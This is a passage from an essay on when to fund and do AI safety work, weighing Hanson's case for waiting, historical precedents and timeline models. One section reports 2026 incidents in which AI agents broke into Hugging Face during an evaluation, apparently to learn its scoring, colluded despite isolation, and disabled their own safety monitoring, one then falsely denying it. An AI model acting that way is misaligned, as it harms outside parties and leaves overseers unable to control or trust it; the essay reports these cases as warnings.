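A planner can therefore put all late dates into one period without knowing how long the tail is. In the middle distribution, the chance of an explosion after 2040 is at most 10%. Using the earlier figure of 800 lives for leverage in 2050, that period adds at most 80 lives to the value of the ten researchers' work, compared with 2,400 from the 15% chance of a start by 2030. If the late explosion came in 2150 and leverage had fallen to zero by then, the total would drop by at most 80 lives. The late period matters much more for training students, where it adds at most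 800 lives, compared with 240 from a start by 2030.

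## Choosing between starting now and waiting

Because the start date is so uncertain, a funder might prefer to keep the money until the danger is closer and easier to understand. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for waiting. He thinks a small group of researchers should watch for signs of trouble while nearly everyone else works on other problems.

### Hanson's case for waiting

One reason to wait is that later workers will know more. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) argues that people have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how they worked. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gives the example of a nuclear plant. Engineers consider every strut that could break and every pipe that could burst, including failures that never happen, but they need a particular design to do it. He also imagines asking people in the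 year 1000 to work on nuclear war or social media addiction, when founding a field to study nuclear war would have been absurd.

Money for AI safety work could instead be invested now to pay for more analysis later. At 3% a year after inflation, it would double in about 23 years. Hanson worries even more about attention, because so many of the people who think seriously about the future think mainly about AI. He would like to see a book with twenty chapters on different futures, only one of them about AI risk. He also fears that if warnings about AI come too early, the public will learn to ignore them, as it has learned to ignore the enthusiasts who have been announcing the age of space colonisation for fifty years.

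Finally, Hanson expects problems to become visible early enough to deal with them. Cars crash often, but each crash is small, and engineers can learn from it. He doubts that many AI problems will require large preparations before "concrete signatures" of them appear. He thinks a dozen researchers could be enough until then, or perhaps a hundred if their work also advances other subjects, such as decision theory.

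This case rested partly on Hanson's 2019 expectation that human-level AI would take at least a century, which now looks far too long. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's relatively cautious panel gives AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

Hanson's own rule is that people should start building a field when the time it takes to build roughly matches the time until they need it. Ord recalls in Forethought that Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance ten years ago, and that it now has hundreds of practitioners. In the middle distribution, there is a 75% chance that AI will do all AI research by 2040. By Hanson's rule, people should therefore start now on a field that takes ten years to build.

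### The role of a sudden local explosion

Hanson accepts that one scenario would justify early work even if the date were unknown. In a 2017 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he describes a small team that finds a big improvement to its AI system. The improved system quickly finds more improvements, while the rest of the world barely advances. Within hours to months, the system becomes more powerful than everyone else combined. Hanson calls this a local intelligence explosion, or "foom".

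Society normally controls powerful organisations through law, competition, social norms and politics. None of these would restrain a system stronger than the rest of the world, so safety would depend on its initial design. There would also be little warning, so anyone who wanted to influence the design would have to start early, without knowing whether they had left enough time.

Hanson thinks the usual controls can keep working if there is no local explosion. If an AI system that schedules taxis stops sending them to passengers, the taxi firm will notice and replace it. An AI system that runs a whole company might seize control of it, but owners already face that risk from human managers. Each owner has good reason to prevent this, and outsiders can protect themselves through liability and insurance. Hanson concludes that a low chance of a local explosion can greatly reduce the social value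 of working on AI risk now. He sees only one other major reason for society to act early, which is to keep all future generations under tight control, and he considers that very hard and not obviously worthwhile.

Hanson thinks a local explosion is unlikely because innovation is rarely "lumpy": progress seldom comes in a few huge jumps. The speed of the best locomotive, for example, rose mostly through small improvements. Lumpiness also affects when human-level AI might arrive. If it is 200 years away on average but could arrive in a single jump, the chance is about 0.5% every year, which Hanson thinks is high enough to justify preparing. If progress is smooth, human-level AI will take roughly 200 years, so it won't arrive next year.

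But smooth progress can also be fast. For example, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has grown quickly without any single jump. So even if Hanson is right that progress is not lumpy, he may have been wrong about the date.

The value of early work also depends on what it achieves if there is no local explosion. Suppose a local explosion has a probability of 2%, and early work is worth 100 units if one happens. If the work is worthless otherwise, its expected value is 2 units. If it is worth 10 units otherwise, its expected value is 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 10, or 11.8 units, and 83% of that comes from the cases without a local explosion. Hanson's conclusion therefore requires both that a local explosion is unlikely and that early work is nearly useless without one.

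### Reasons to start without a local explosion

A commenter on a *Linkpost* to Hanson's 2022 essay objected that Hanson gives his own argument for safety instead of engaging with the arguments for risk. This is a fair complaint about his comparison with human coups, which depends on owners being able to detect and replace a disloyal AI system about as easily as a disloyal manager. Many safety researchers doubt that they could.

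Another reply, from the computer scientist Wei Dai, was that anyone who expects to work on a problem eventually has to decide which warning sign would leave enough time to solve it. The choice depends on how hard the problem is, how much tools will improve and how well present resources can be converted into future ones. Someone who doesn't expect a local explosion can still reasonably judge that the right sign has already appeared and want to start now. Hanson answered that human-level AI was not remotely close, and that the public can't simply believe researchers who ask for more money for their own field. That suspicion is healthy, but people outside AI safety, including superforecasters, now also forecast AI within decades.

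Saving also works better for money than for people. A funder can invest money and have more to spend in 2040, but a researcher who takes another job this year does not increase the number of safety researchers available then. If clear warning signs eventually attract a lot of money, the funder's savings will add to a large supply of funding at a time when qualified researchers may be scarce.

Gradual acceleration is another reason to start early. Suppose a warning sign appears when AI is six years of ordinary progress away from causing a catastrophe, and a safety programme takes four years. At the ordinary pace, a programme started when the sign appears would finish two years before the catastrophe. If AI progress becomes three times as fast, the sign comes only two years before the catastrophe, and the programme finishes two years too late. This could happen if all the leading companies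 sped up together, even if no single system overtook the rest of the world.

This reason is weaker than the one from a local explosion, because rival companies and governments would have systems of similar strength and might still contain one that failed. It also applies only to work that takes longer than the warning lasts. A one-year project could wait for the sign in both cases. Gradual acceleration therefore supports starting only slow work now, such as legislation and long research programmes.

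### How earlier attempts turned out

History offers few tests of early action on a new danger. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) lists six features that would make a past case comparable to AI safety work:

- The problem is unlike earlier ones.
- Few respected scientists are worried.
- The prediction is complicated.
- The response is useful only against that problem.
- People get little feedback on whether it is working.
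- They start at least 15 years ahead.

Very few successful efforts have all six, which could mean that such efforts usually fail or just that people rarely try.

The physicist Leó Szilárd's work is a fairly close precedent for early AI safety work. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone had discovered fission and 11 years before the first atomic bomb. Katja Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings. Szilárd correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could produce enormously powerful bombs and that they could matter in the conflict with Germany. But the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

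Szilárd's later attempts had mixed results. He persuaded many physicists to withhold sensitive findings, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published a paper that led several powers to start weapons programmes. Grace thinks the secrecy probably slowed the German project on average, though it may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. In 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt. An advisory committee followed, but it does not seem to be why the American programme later sped up.

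Szilárd predicted well, but had difficulty influencing decisions. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on how Szilárd and other scientists failed to influence decisions about the bomb. Langosco accepts that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with, but is not fully convinced that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions. For AI safety, this is a reason to build political knowledge and contacts early, because they take time to build and remain useful if the technical details change.

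The scientists who first combined DNA from different organisms had more control over events. *Session I Keynote Baltimore* (Baltimore, 2022) reproduces a letter in which they asked the US National Academies to study the danger, although no hazard had yet been established. In July 1974 a committee called for a pause in a large category of experiments. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, the pause worked. In February 1975, about 150 scientists and physicians met at Asilomar in California and graded the experiments by risk. They ruled some out and allowed others under suitable containment.

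Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can act before anyone is hurt. It is weaker evidence for starting decades ahead, because the scientists already knew which experiments they wanted to do and could stop them themselves. Nobody can tell from the outcome whether the precautions prevented a disaster, since the danger was hypothetical. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) compares the case with preparations for advanced AI. Like the Asilomar scientists, and unlike Szilárd in 1934, today's AI safety researchers can experiment on existing systems, but most of them can't stop AI development on their own.

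### The incidents of 2026 as warnings

Hanson expected AI problems to appear first on a small scale in real systems, where people could study them. Several incidents in 2026 fit that description. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October.

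These are the concrete signatures Hanson asked for. The systems exist, the failures happened, and investigators could examine what the agents did. He advises dealing with the problem in such a situation, so by his own standard, at least the work on controlling AI agents should no longer wait. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that it was already a fine time to work on actual problems such as computer security and deepfakes.

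The incidents also support Hanson's prediction that small failures would come before large ones. Researchers who study these agents today know much more about what can go wrong than researchers who had to imagine them twenty years ago. This is evidence for waiting when no relevant system exists yet.

But the incidents count against his confidence in ordinary controls. The break-in harmed an outside organisation, so the risk did not fall only on the owner. Hundreds of agents also worked together instead of keeping each other in check. They all belonged to one company, though, so this is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

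Warnings from future AI systems may be harder to see than car crashes, which are useful warnings because cars can't conceal them. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI discovered both cases, but a more capable system might hide the same behaviour better.

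In the middle distribution, there is a 40% chance that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2030. If that happens, the incidents of 2026 will have come at most four and a half years earlier. That is enough time for many experiments but perhaps too little for an international agreement. A planner who waits for a clearer warning could lose much of that time.

### Which work to do first

Whether to start now or wait depends on the kind of work. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord described five effects that make early work more or less valuable. Nearsightedness favours waiting, and the other four favour starting early.

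Nearsightedness is the difficulty of seeing the shape of a distant problem. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer, only to learn that another risk was more important, that regulation would have worked better or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Even people with foresight can be nearsighted. In a case AI Impacts discusses, H. G. Wells wrote in 1914 about a world with atomic bombs, but his bombs were small and burned indefinitely, so precautions designed for them would have been of little use against the real ones. Nearsightedness is a reason to delay specific technical research until the relevant systems exist. AI agents already exist in 2026, so it is not a reason to delay research on them.

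Course setting means finding out whether an effort is going in the right direction. If a hundred people plan to spend ten years on the wrong risk, a correction after one year redirects 900 person-years of work, while a correction after nine years redirects only 100. This favours researching priorities now, including through small technical projects that test whether a suspected danger is real.

The value of self-improvement, which covers education, better organisation and political influence, depends on how much time is left to use it. Suppose three years of study make a researcher 50% more productive afterwards. With 30 years left, studying first yields the equivalent of 40.5 years of work instead of 30. With five years left, it yields three instead of five. Studying first yields more work only if more than nine years are left, so a long degree is a good choice if the explosion starts in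 2045 and a poor one if it starts in 2030. Shorter training can be worthwhile in both cases.

Growth means using work now to create more work later, through investment, fundraising or recruitment. Ord thought that an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred extra hours. In 2009 he helped to found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. But a movement that grows by 30% a year needs almost 18 years to become a hundred times larger, and in four years it doesn't even triple. Ord also warns that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse. Growth favours recruiting and teaching now, especially for later start dates.

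The last effect, serial depth, matters when each step has to wait for the one before. If a safety method needs five experiments in a row and each takes a year, the work will take at least five years however many researchers join. This favours starting the first steps of long research programmes now. Ord was least certain about this effect, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

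In 2014, Ord concluded from these effects that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most specific research until later. He thought specific research done then could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But he made exceptions for early research that revealed which risks were credible, attracted academics or kept a movement from becoming too abstract.

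Ord's advice depended on having plenty of time. In the survey he used, the median date for human-level AI was 2040 among the experts overall and 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Many forecasts are now much earlier, and researchers can study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. Both changes favour more direct research than in 2014, but they do not rule out slower work. In Forethought, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI before then. Even if transformative AI would make the book worthless, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

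### Whether later AI labour will make today's work redundant

An intelligence explosion would also produce AI safety researchers. OpenAI's chips might run 20 million AI researchers, and if 1% of them worked on safety, there would be 200,000 AI safety researchers. It may seem pointless to spend a year on a question that AI systems could soon answer in an afternoon.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the returns to work diminish. A common assumption is that they are logarithmic, so that each doubling of total work adds the same benefit. The benefit of one extra unit is then proportional to 1/W, where W is the total amount of work people and AI systems ever do on the question. The calculation goes as follows:

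1. If no further work follows, an extra unit today has a value of 1/W. Call this 100%.
2. If AI systems later do 100 times as much work, the total is 101W, and the same unit is worth 1/101, or about 1%.
3. If both outcomes have a probability of 50%, the expected value is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 1%, or about 50%.

| Chance that AI does 100 times as much work in time | Value of a unit of work today |
|---|---|
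| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 2% |

A loss of half is often too small to change a decision, because the best project of one kind may be several times better than the best project of another. With a 90% chance of later AI work, the loss is about ninefold and would usually change the decision. The same assumption implies a rule for dividing effort between equally important questions. A question with a 50% chance of getting all that AI work should get about half as much human work today as a question with no chance of it, and one with a 90% chance should get about a tenth.

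A probability above 90% is hard to justify for most safety questions. AI systems may become good engineers well before they are good at conceptual or philosophical work. The company with the strongest systems may not use them for safety, and outside researchers may not have access to them. People may also need the answer earlier than they expect. Above all, they can't simply accept an AI system's own answer about whether it is trustworthy.

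The danger is probably greater if nobody uses AI for safety research. If an extra unit of work prevents twice as much harm in that case, its expected value returns to about 100%, and the prospect of later AI labour is no reason to wait. But work could also achieve less in such a badly prepared world, which would lower its expected value instead.

The questions most suitable for postponing are those that people won't have to answer until after AI has transformed research, such as how to divide up distant galaxies. Preparations with unavoidable delays are much less suitable, because even a million AI researchers can't instantly build a system for detecting new diseases or persuade a parliament to pass a law. Work that helps people use AI for safety research also has to come first.

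Some human research could become more valuable if AI systems later build on it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that people can hand unfinished research programmes to AI systems, which could then complete work that would have taken humans decades. Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years on a question and AI later does the equivalent of 10,000. One more ordinary researcher-year would add almost nothing to that total. But a year spent defining the problem well enough to make the AI work 1% more productive would add the equivalent of 100 researcher-years.

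Commenters on the post reasonably objected that companies with most of the computing power might ignore a programme they don't respect, and that a mistaken programme could send AI researchers in the wrong direction. One commenter thought that short timelines still make long-term research about a tenth as useful. Researchers also have a personal interest in believing that their unfinished work will matter. The handover argument is therefore strongest for work that makes AI research easier to direct and check, and it can't justify every long-term project.

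For the ten researchers in the original example, the leverage was 16,000 lives if the explosion starts in 2030. If that figure did not already allow for AI labour, a 50% chance of a hundred times more work would reduce it to about 8,100, and a 90% chance to about 1,700. Even 1,700 is about twice the 800 lives for a start in 2050, although later AI labour could reduce the 2050 figure too.

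## Weighing early dates against late ones

People who start safety work now still have to choose which possible date of the intelligence explosion to prepare for. An early date may be the better choice even if a later one is more likely. If the explosion comes early, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, so each extra year of work counts for more.

Suppose a safety problem will have received 1,000 researcher-years of work if the explosion starts in 2030, and 10,000 if it starts in 2050. If an extra researcher-year achieves ten times as much when the total is a tenth as large, work aimed at 2030 is worth more unless 2050 is at least ten times as likely as 2030. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) makes this argument precise with two models.

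### Why an extra year of work achieves less in a larger total

Both models assume logarithmic returns, as the calculation about later AI labour did. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt derives this assumption from ignorance:

1. A problem has a difficulty D, which is the amount of work that solves it. Any smaller amount achieves nothing.
2. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. Suppose it lies between x and y, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it.
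3. The chance that a total of W units of work is enough is then **ln(W/x) / ln(y/x)**.
4. One extra unit makes a difference only if D lies just above W. The chance of that is the slope of the curve in step 3, which is **1 / (W × ln(y/x))**.

For example, if D is between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, 1,000 researcher-years of work give a 25% chance of success and 10,000 give 50%. An extra researcher-year raises the chance by about 0.011 percentage points at 1,000 and by a tenth of that at 10,000. The width of the range matters much less than W. Even if the difficulty is uncertain by six orders of magnitude for one date and three for the other, the comparison changes only by a factor of two.

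The derivation fails if people know something definite about how difficult the problem is. For example, if every solution requires at least 5,000 researcher-years of routine testing, an extra researcher-year is worthless when the total is 1,000, so only the 2050 version of the problem is worth working on.

Safety research consists of many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argues that such a field should show roughly the same pattern as a single problem. Suppose there are as many problems that take 100 to 1,000 researcher-years as problems that take 10 to 100, and the harder ones are no more useful. Solving the harder group then takes ten times the work for the same benefit. Returns can fall more slowly if people work on every problem at once. In a simulation of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, doubling the work from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of an extra unit by a factor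 of only 1.4.

### Comparing the direct value of work

Cotton-Barratt's early period covers human-level AI within 20 years of 2015, and the late period covers the following 50 years. The value of an extra unit of work aimed at either period is the probability p that AI arrives then, multiplied by the chance that the unit makes the difference. That chance is proportional to n/W, where n measures how relevant today's work will be. Dividing the early value by the late one gives:

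**v(early)/v(late) = p(early)/p(late) × n(early)/n(late) × W(late)/W(early)**

The three ratios are:

- **Probability:** how likely the early period is compared with the late one.
- **Relevance:** how much of its usefulness today's work keeps, compared with work done just before AI arrives. If work aimed at the early period keeps half and work aimed at the late one keeps a third, the ratio is 1.5.
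- **Total work:** all the relevant work that people will have done before they need a solution, including past work. Here the late period is on top, because a larger late total makes an extra unit less valuable there.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied guesses for these ratios and for a fourth, which the other model uses.

| Ratio | Guesses | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
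| Relevance, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past work, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Work aimed at early AI was therefore worth about three times as much as work aimed at late AI, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

To estimate the ratio of total work when future funding is uncertain, Cotton-Barratt says to average 1/W instead of W, where W is the total work. Suppose the late total is equally likely to be 1,000 or 100,000 researcher-years. The average is 50,500, but an extra researcher-year is worth as much as if the total were certain to be about 1,980, because it does much more in the poorly funded case. Using the average would understate the value of late work by a factor of about 25.

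### When work today attracts more work

The calculation so far assumes that today's work doesn't affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model instead assumes that total work on each problem grows exponentially, and that anything that raises the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on.

With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% higher adds the same chance of success whether it is large or small. The size of the future total therefore drops out of the comparison. What matters is how much one unit adds to the total today, and it adds a larger percentage to a problem that people have worked on less. If H is the work done so far:

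**v(early)/v(late) = p(early)/p(late) × H(late)/H(early)**

The medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so late work is about one and a half times as valuable as early work.

Neither model is realistic, because a field can't grow exponentially forever and work usually attracts at least some further work. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two and concludes that people who prepare for late dates should aim mainly to draw others into the field. This agrees with Ord's 2014 case for growing the field.

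### How much the guesses leave open

The guesses behind the medians vary so widely that the direct model's highest result is more than a thousand times its lowest. Multiplying the lowest guesses gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, so late work would be worth about eight times as much as early work. The highest guesses give 1.7 × 3 × 30, so early work would be worth 153 times as much as late work.

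The finding that early dates have the advantage is less fragile than the estimate of its size. With the probability ratio at its median of 0.22, 19 of the 25 combinations of the five guesses for relevance and the five for total work favour early dates. But if the slow decline in the simulation of 100 problems held throughout, ten times as much work would make an extra unit only about 3.2 times less valuable. The direct model would then give 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or just over 1, and neither period would have a real advantage.

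The guesses also date from 2015. If the probability for the 2030s is spread evenly, the middle distribution gives about a 58% chance that AI will take over all AI research by 2035, when Cotton-Barratt's early period ends. That leaves at most 42% for later dates, so the ratio of early to late probability is at least 1.3. This is about six times the old median, although full automation of AI research is not quite the same event as human-level AI. The ratio can also change quickly. In 2026 Greenblatt told readers of Redwood Research that his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 had risen from around 15% to a bit below 30%, which more than doubles the odds.

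The ratio of past work on late AI to past work on early AI has probably fallen. In 2015 the median guess was that people had done three times as much work on late AI as on early AI. Since then, many researchers have studied the systems that companies are building now. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical safety workers, and research on language models is one of the three largest categories. If the ratio is now below 1, the growth model favours late dates more strongly than it did with the 2015 ratio, given the same probabilities.

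Preparing for an unlikely early date usually looks foolish afterwards, another drawback that neither model includes. If early AI has a 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that people who were right to prepare for it will seem to have wasted their time. Cotton-Barratt expected this to discourage work on early dates. He also warned that a large and confident effort could make it harder to get attention for later dates if the danger didn't arrive early.

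### The dispute in 2026

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill compare full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They add a factor that Cotton-Barratt left out, the value of the future if humanity avoids an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to go well.

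They therefore separate work that reduces takeover risk from work that improves the future if there is no takeover. The first is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The second, such as preventing a coup that uses AI, is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

To estimate how good the future would be, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all its possible value lies in outcomes close to the best achievable. They then separately estimate the chance of meeting each of four conditions for such an outcome, given that there is no takeover and that the earlier conditions hold.

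| Condition | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| People reflect well and different value systems can bargain | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
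| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

On Taylor's numbers, the future is worth about 30% more if the intelligence explosion happens in 2035 than if it happens in 2027, and on MacAskill's it is worth about 50% more. Someone who wants to reduce takeover risk should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if their work would remove at least about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points of risk there for every point it would remove in the 2035 scenario.

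MacAskill and Taylor give extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future looks worse for 2027. But the row for it accounts for a difference of only 5% to 8%. Most of the gap comes from the last two conditions, partly because power could still be very concentrated even if more than 20 people shared it. The estimates for these two conditions also have the least support. Taylor calls them "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the fourth condition.

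MacAskill and Taylor also rate 2035 well above 2045, by 58% on MacAskill's numbers and 93% on Taylor's. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 given in the note, which would reduce the 93% to 75%.) The main reason is China's chance of gaining a decisive lead over everyone else, which Taylor puts at 10% if automation comes in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. Taylor puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about half if China gains that lead. Someone who expects the United States to keep its lead would get a different result. MacAskill and Taylor write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could make 2027 rank best.

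Their advice depends on the kind of work. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who want to reduce takeover risk should probably prepare for early dates, because they can start at once. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, since tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well in two years. People who want to improve the future after a successful transition should plan for about 2045, mainly because a takeover seems less likely then. In the running example, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80% for 2030 and 90% for 2050, so the same improvement is worth 12.5% more in 2050.

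The advice to funders is harder to reconcile with diminishing returns. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* expects share listings by Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies to enrich people committed to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that supports AI safety research. In the direct model, this money raises the late total and makes an extra late dollar less valuable. MacAskill and Taylor answer that funders may later be able to hire AIs as researchers, whose numbers can grow much faster than those of human staff. If that doesn't happen, the case for funding later dates is weaker.

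### Greenblatt's case for early dates

Greenblatt thinks most people working on AI safety should focus on early dates, though he accepts that the date is very uncertain. His main reasons each affect a different factor in the calculation. Early dates are riskier, which raises q. They are more neglected, which lowers W, because governments and other groups will have had less time to respond. They are also easier to plan for, which raises n, because people already know the likely companies, techniques and political leaders. But a detailed plan can go out of date quickly. Ord observes that neither transformers nor large language models existed nine years before his 2026 essay.

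The argument from risk has an exception. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as work increases, extra work has the most effect when success and failure are about equally likely. On the standard logistic curve, the effect is proportional to the risk multiplied by the chance of success. For someone who expects a 95% risk in an early explosion and 50% in a late one, these products are 0.0475 (0.95 × 0.05) and 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). Extra work then has about five times as much effect in the late explosion, even though the early one is more dangerous.

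The date of automation may also be the wrong date to plan around. *Timelines to what?*, an essay on the blog Multiplier, suggests asking instead when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. Some of these decisions come before AI can do all AI research and some come after. In a conversation reported in the essay, Greenblatt gave rough estimates of the share of this "decision importance" that falls in each period. The essay then multiplies each share by a guess at how much a person's work matters in that period, and scales the results to add up to 100%.

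| Period | Decision importance | Multiplier for leverage | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Greenblatt's shares fall later than his automation forecast, which has a median of March 2031. The years before 2029 are the most important only because of the multipliers. The multipliers come from a 2024 survey on a somewhat different question and, by the essay's own account, may be completely wrong.

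The effect on real choices can be large. Suppose someone is considering a master's degree in public policy that takes up 2027 and 2028, makes them 40% more effective afterwards and has no effect after 2036. Without the degree, they can work in periods that together have 60% of the decision importance. With it, they miss the first 15%, but the remaining 45% counts 1.4 times, which makes 63%, so the degree is slightly better. With the adjusted shares, the total is 61% with the degree and 87% without it. Skipping the degree is better whenever the multiplier for the years before 2029 exceeds 1.2, so this conclusion doesn't depend on a figure as high as 3.

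It is easy to count risk twice in such a calculation. A decision matters partly because a catastrophe may depend on it, so decision importance already includes much of q and V. The multiplier should therefore reflect only neglect and ease of planning, as it does in the essay. Adding another factor for the danger of early dates would count that danger again.

### When the best target changes

Suppose the ten researchers in the running example can now choose which period's AI systems to design their work for, and the work is useless in any other period. As before, its leverage is 16,000 lives for 2030 and 800 for 2050. If leverage falls by the same proportion every year, it is about 7,600 lives for 2035, a figure that can represent the years from 2031 to 2040.

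These figures fit the direct model. Relevance and total work together account for the tenfold fall in s, the share of the risk that the work removes. With Cotton-Barratt's median of 1.5 for relevance, total work has to be about 6.7 times larger by 2050 than by 2030, which means growth of 10% a year. Multiplying each leverage by the chance that the explosion starts in that period gives the expected number of lives saved:

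| Start date distribution | Aim at dates to 2030 | Aim at 2031 to 2040 | Aim at dates after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4,800 | 760 | 16 |
| Middle | 2,400 | 1,140 | at most 80 |
| Long | 800 | 760 | about 160 |

The early target is clearly better in the short and middle distributions, even though the middle one gives the 2030s the same probability as the years to 2030. Targeting the 2030s becomes better when they are more than 2.1 times as likely as the earlier period. In the long distribution, the rounded probabilities make them twice as likely, so the early target is slightly better. With the unrounded probabilities of 4.2% and 10.5%, targeting the 2030s is better, by about 800 lives to 670. Targeting dates after 2040 would be better than the early target only if those dates were more than 20 times as likely as dates to 2030.

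Faster growth in the field moves the switching point. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical safety workers has been growing by 21% a year, and the number of policy and other non-technical workers by about 30%. Its count of workers may be too low, but this comparison uses only the growth rate. If total work grows by 25% a year instead of 10%, leverage for 2035 falls to about 4,000 lives. An intelligence explosion would then have to be four times as likely in the 2030s as in the earlier period to justify the later target, and the early target is better under all three distributions.

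The value of the future, by contrast, favors targeting the 2030s. With the original growth rate, raising the 2030s figures by MacAskill and Taylor's 30% to 50% brings them to the equivalent of 990 to 1,140 lives in the long distribution, enough to beat the early target. In the middle distribution, they reach at most 1,710, well below the early target's 2,400.

Work can also remain useful outside the period it was designed for. Greenblatt expects work aimed at early dates to carry over to later ones better than the reverse. For example, early work might keep half its value in the 2030s, while work aimed at the 2030s might keep a quarter of its value if the explosion comes sooner. In the long distribution, early work would then be worth 800 + 380 = 1,180 lives, and work aimed at the 2030s would be worth 760 + 200 = 960.

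The growth model is more favourable to late dates. If each period has received the same amount of past work, the value of a target is proportional to p × q. We take q to be 20% before the 2030s, 17% during the 2030s and 10% beyond 2040. Under the long distribution, p × q is then 1%, 1.7% and 2%, which favours aiming beyond 2040 for researchers whose work mainly attracts others. Under the middle distribution it is 3%, 2.5% and at most 1%, which still favours the early target. But if preparation for the 2030s has received only half as much past work as preparation for earlier dates, the 2.5% doubles to 5% and the 2030s become the best target.

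## Spreading spending over the possible dates

The ten researchers have to choose one target for their work, but a funder can cover several dates by spending some money now and saving the rest. Savings grow, and later spending can draw on better information. But if the explosion comes before the savings are spent, they would be worth nothing.

Suppose a funder saves $100 for a year at a return of 5% after inflation. In the middle distribution, there is a 40% chance that AI will take over all AI research by the end of 2030, which is about 12% a year. If money becomes useless then, the savings have an expected value of 0.88 × $105, or $92, so spending now is better. If money becomes useless only when an explosion starts, the risk is about 4% a year and the expected value is $101.

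This calculation treats every dollar as equally useful, so under it the best choice is to spend either everything or nothing. With diminishing returns, however, a funder usually does better by spending some money in every period.

### Setting aside a share for each date

Dickens (2020), in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, compared several simple models and found no strong case for either giving now or giving later. Giving later looked better if there were no other donors and the movement didn't grow. Spending by outsiders and faster growth both favoured giving now. If work reduced the risk only temporarily, the best plan was to spend a share of the budget in each period.

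Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, turns this into a simple rule. Dickens assumes that donations stop mattering at the explosion and that a donor who knew the date would give the same amount every year until then. Such a donor would give 20% of the starting sum each year if the explosion were five years away, and 10% if it were ten years away. A donor who considers the two dates equally likely puts half the money into each plan, giving 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

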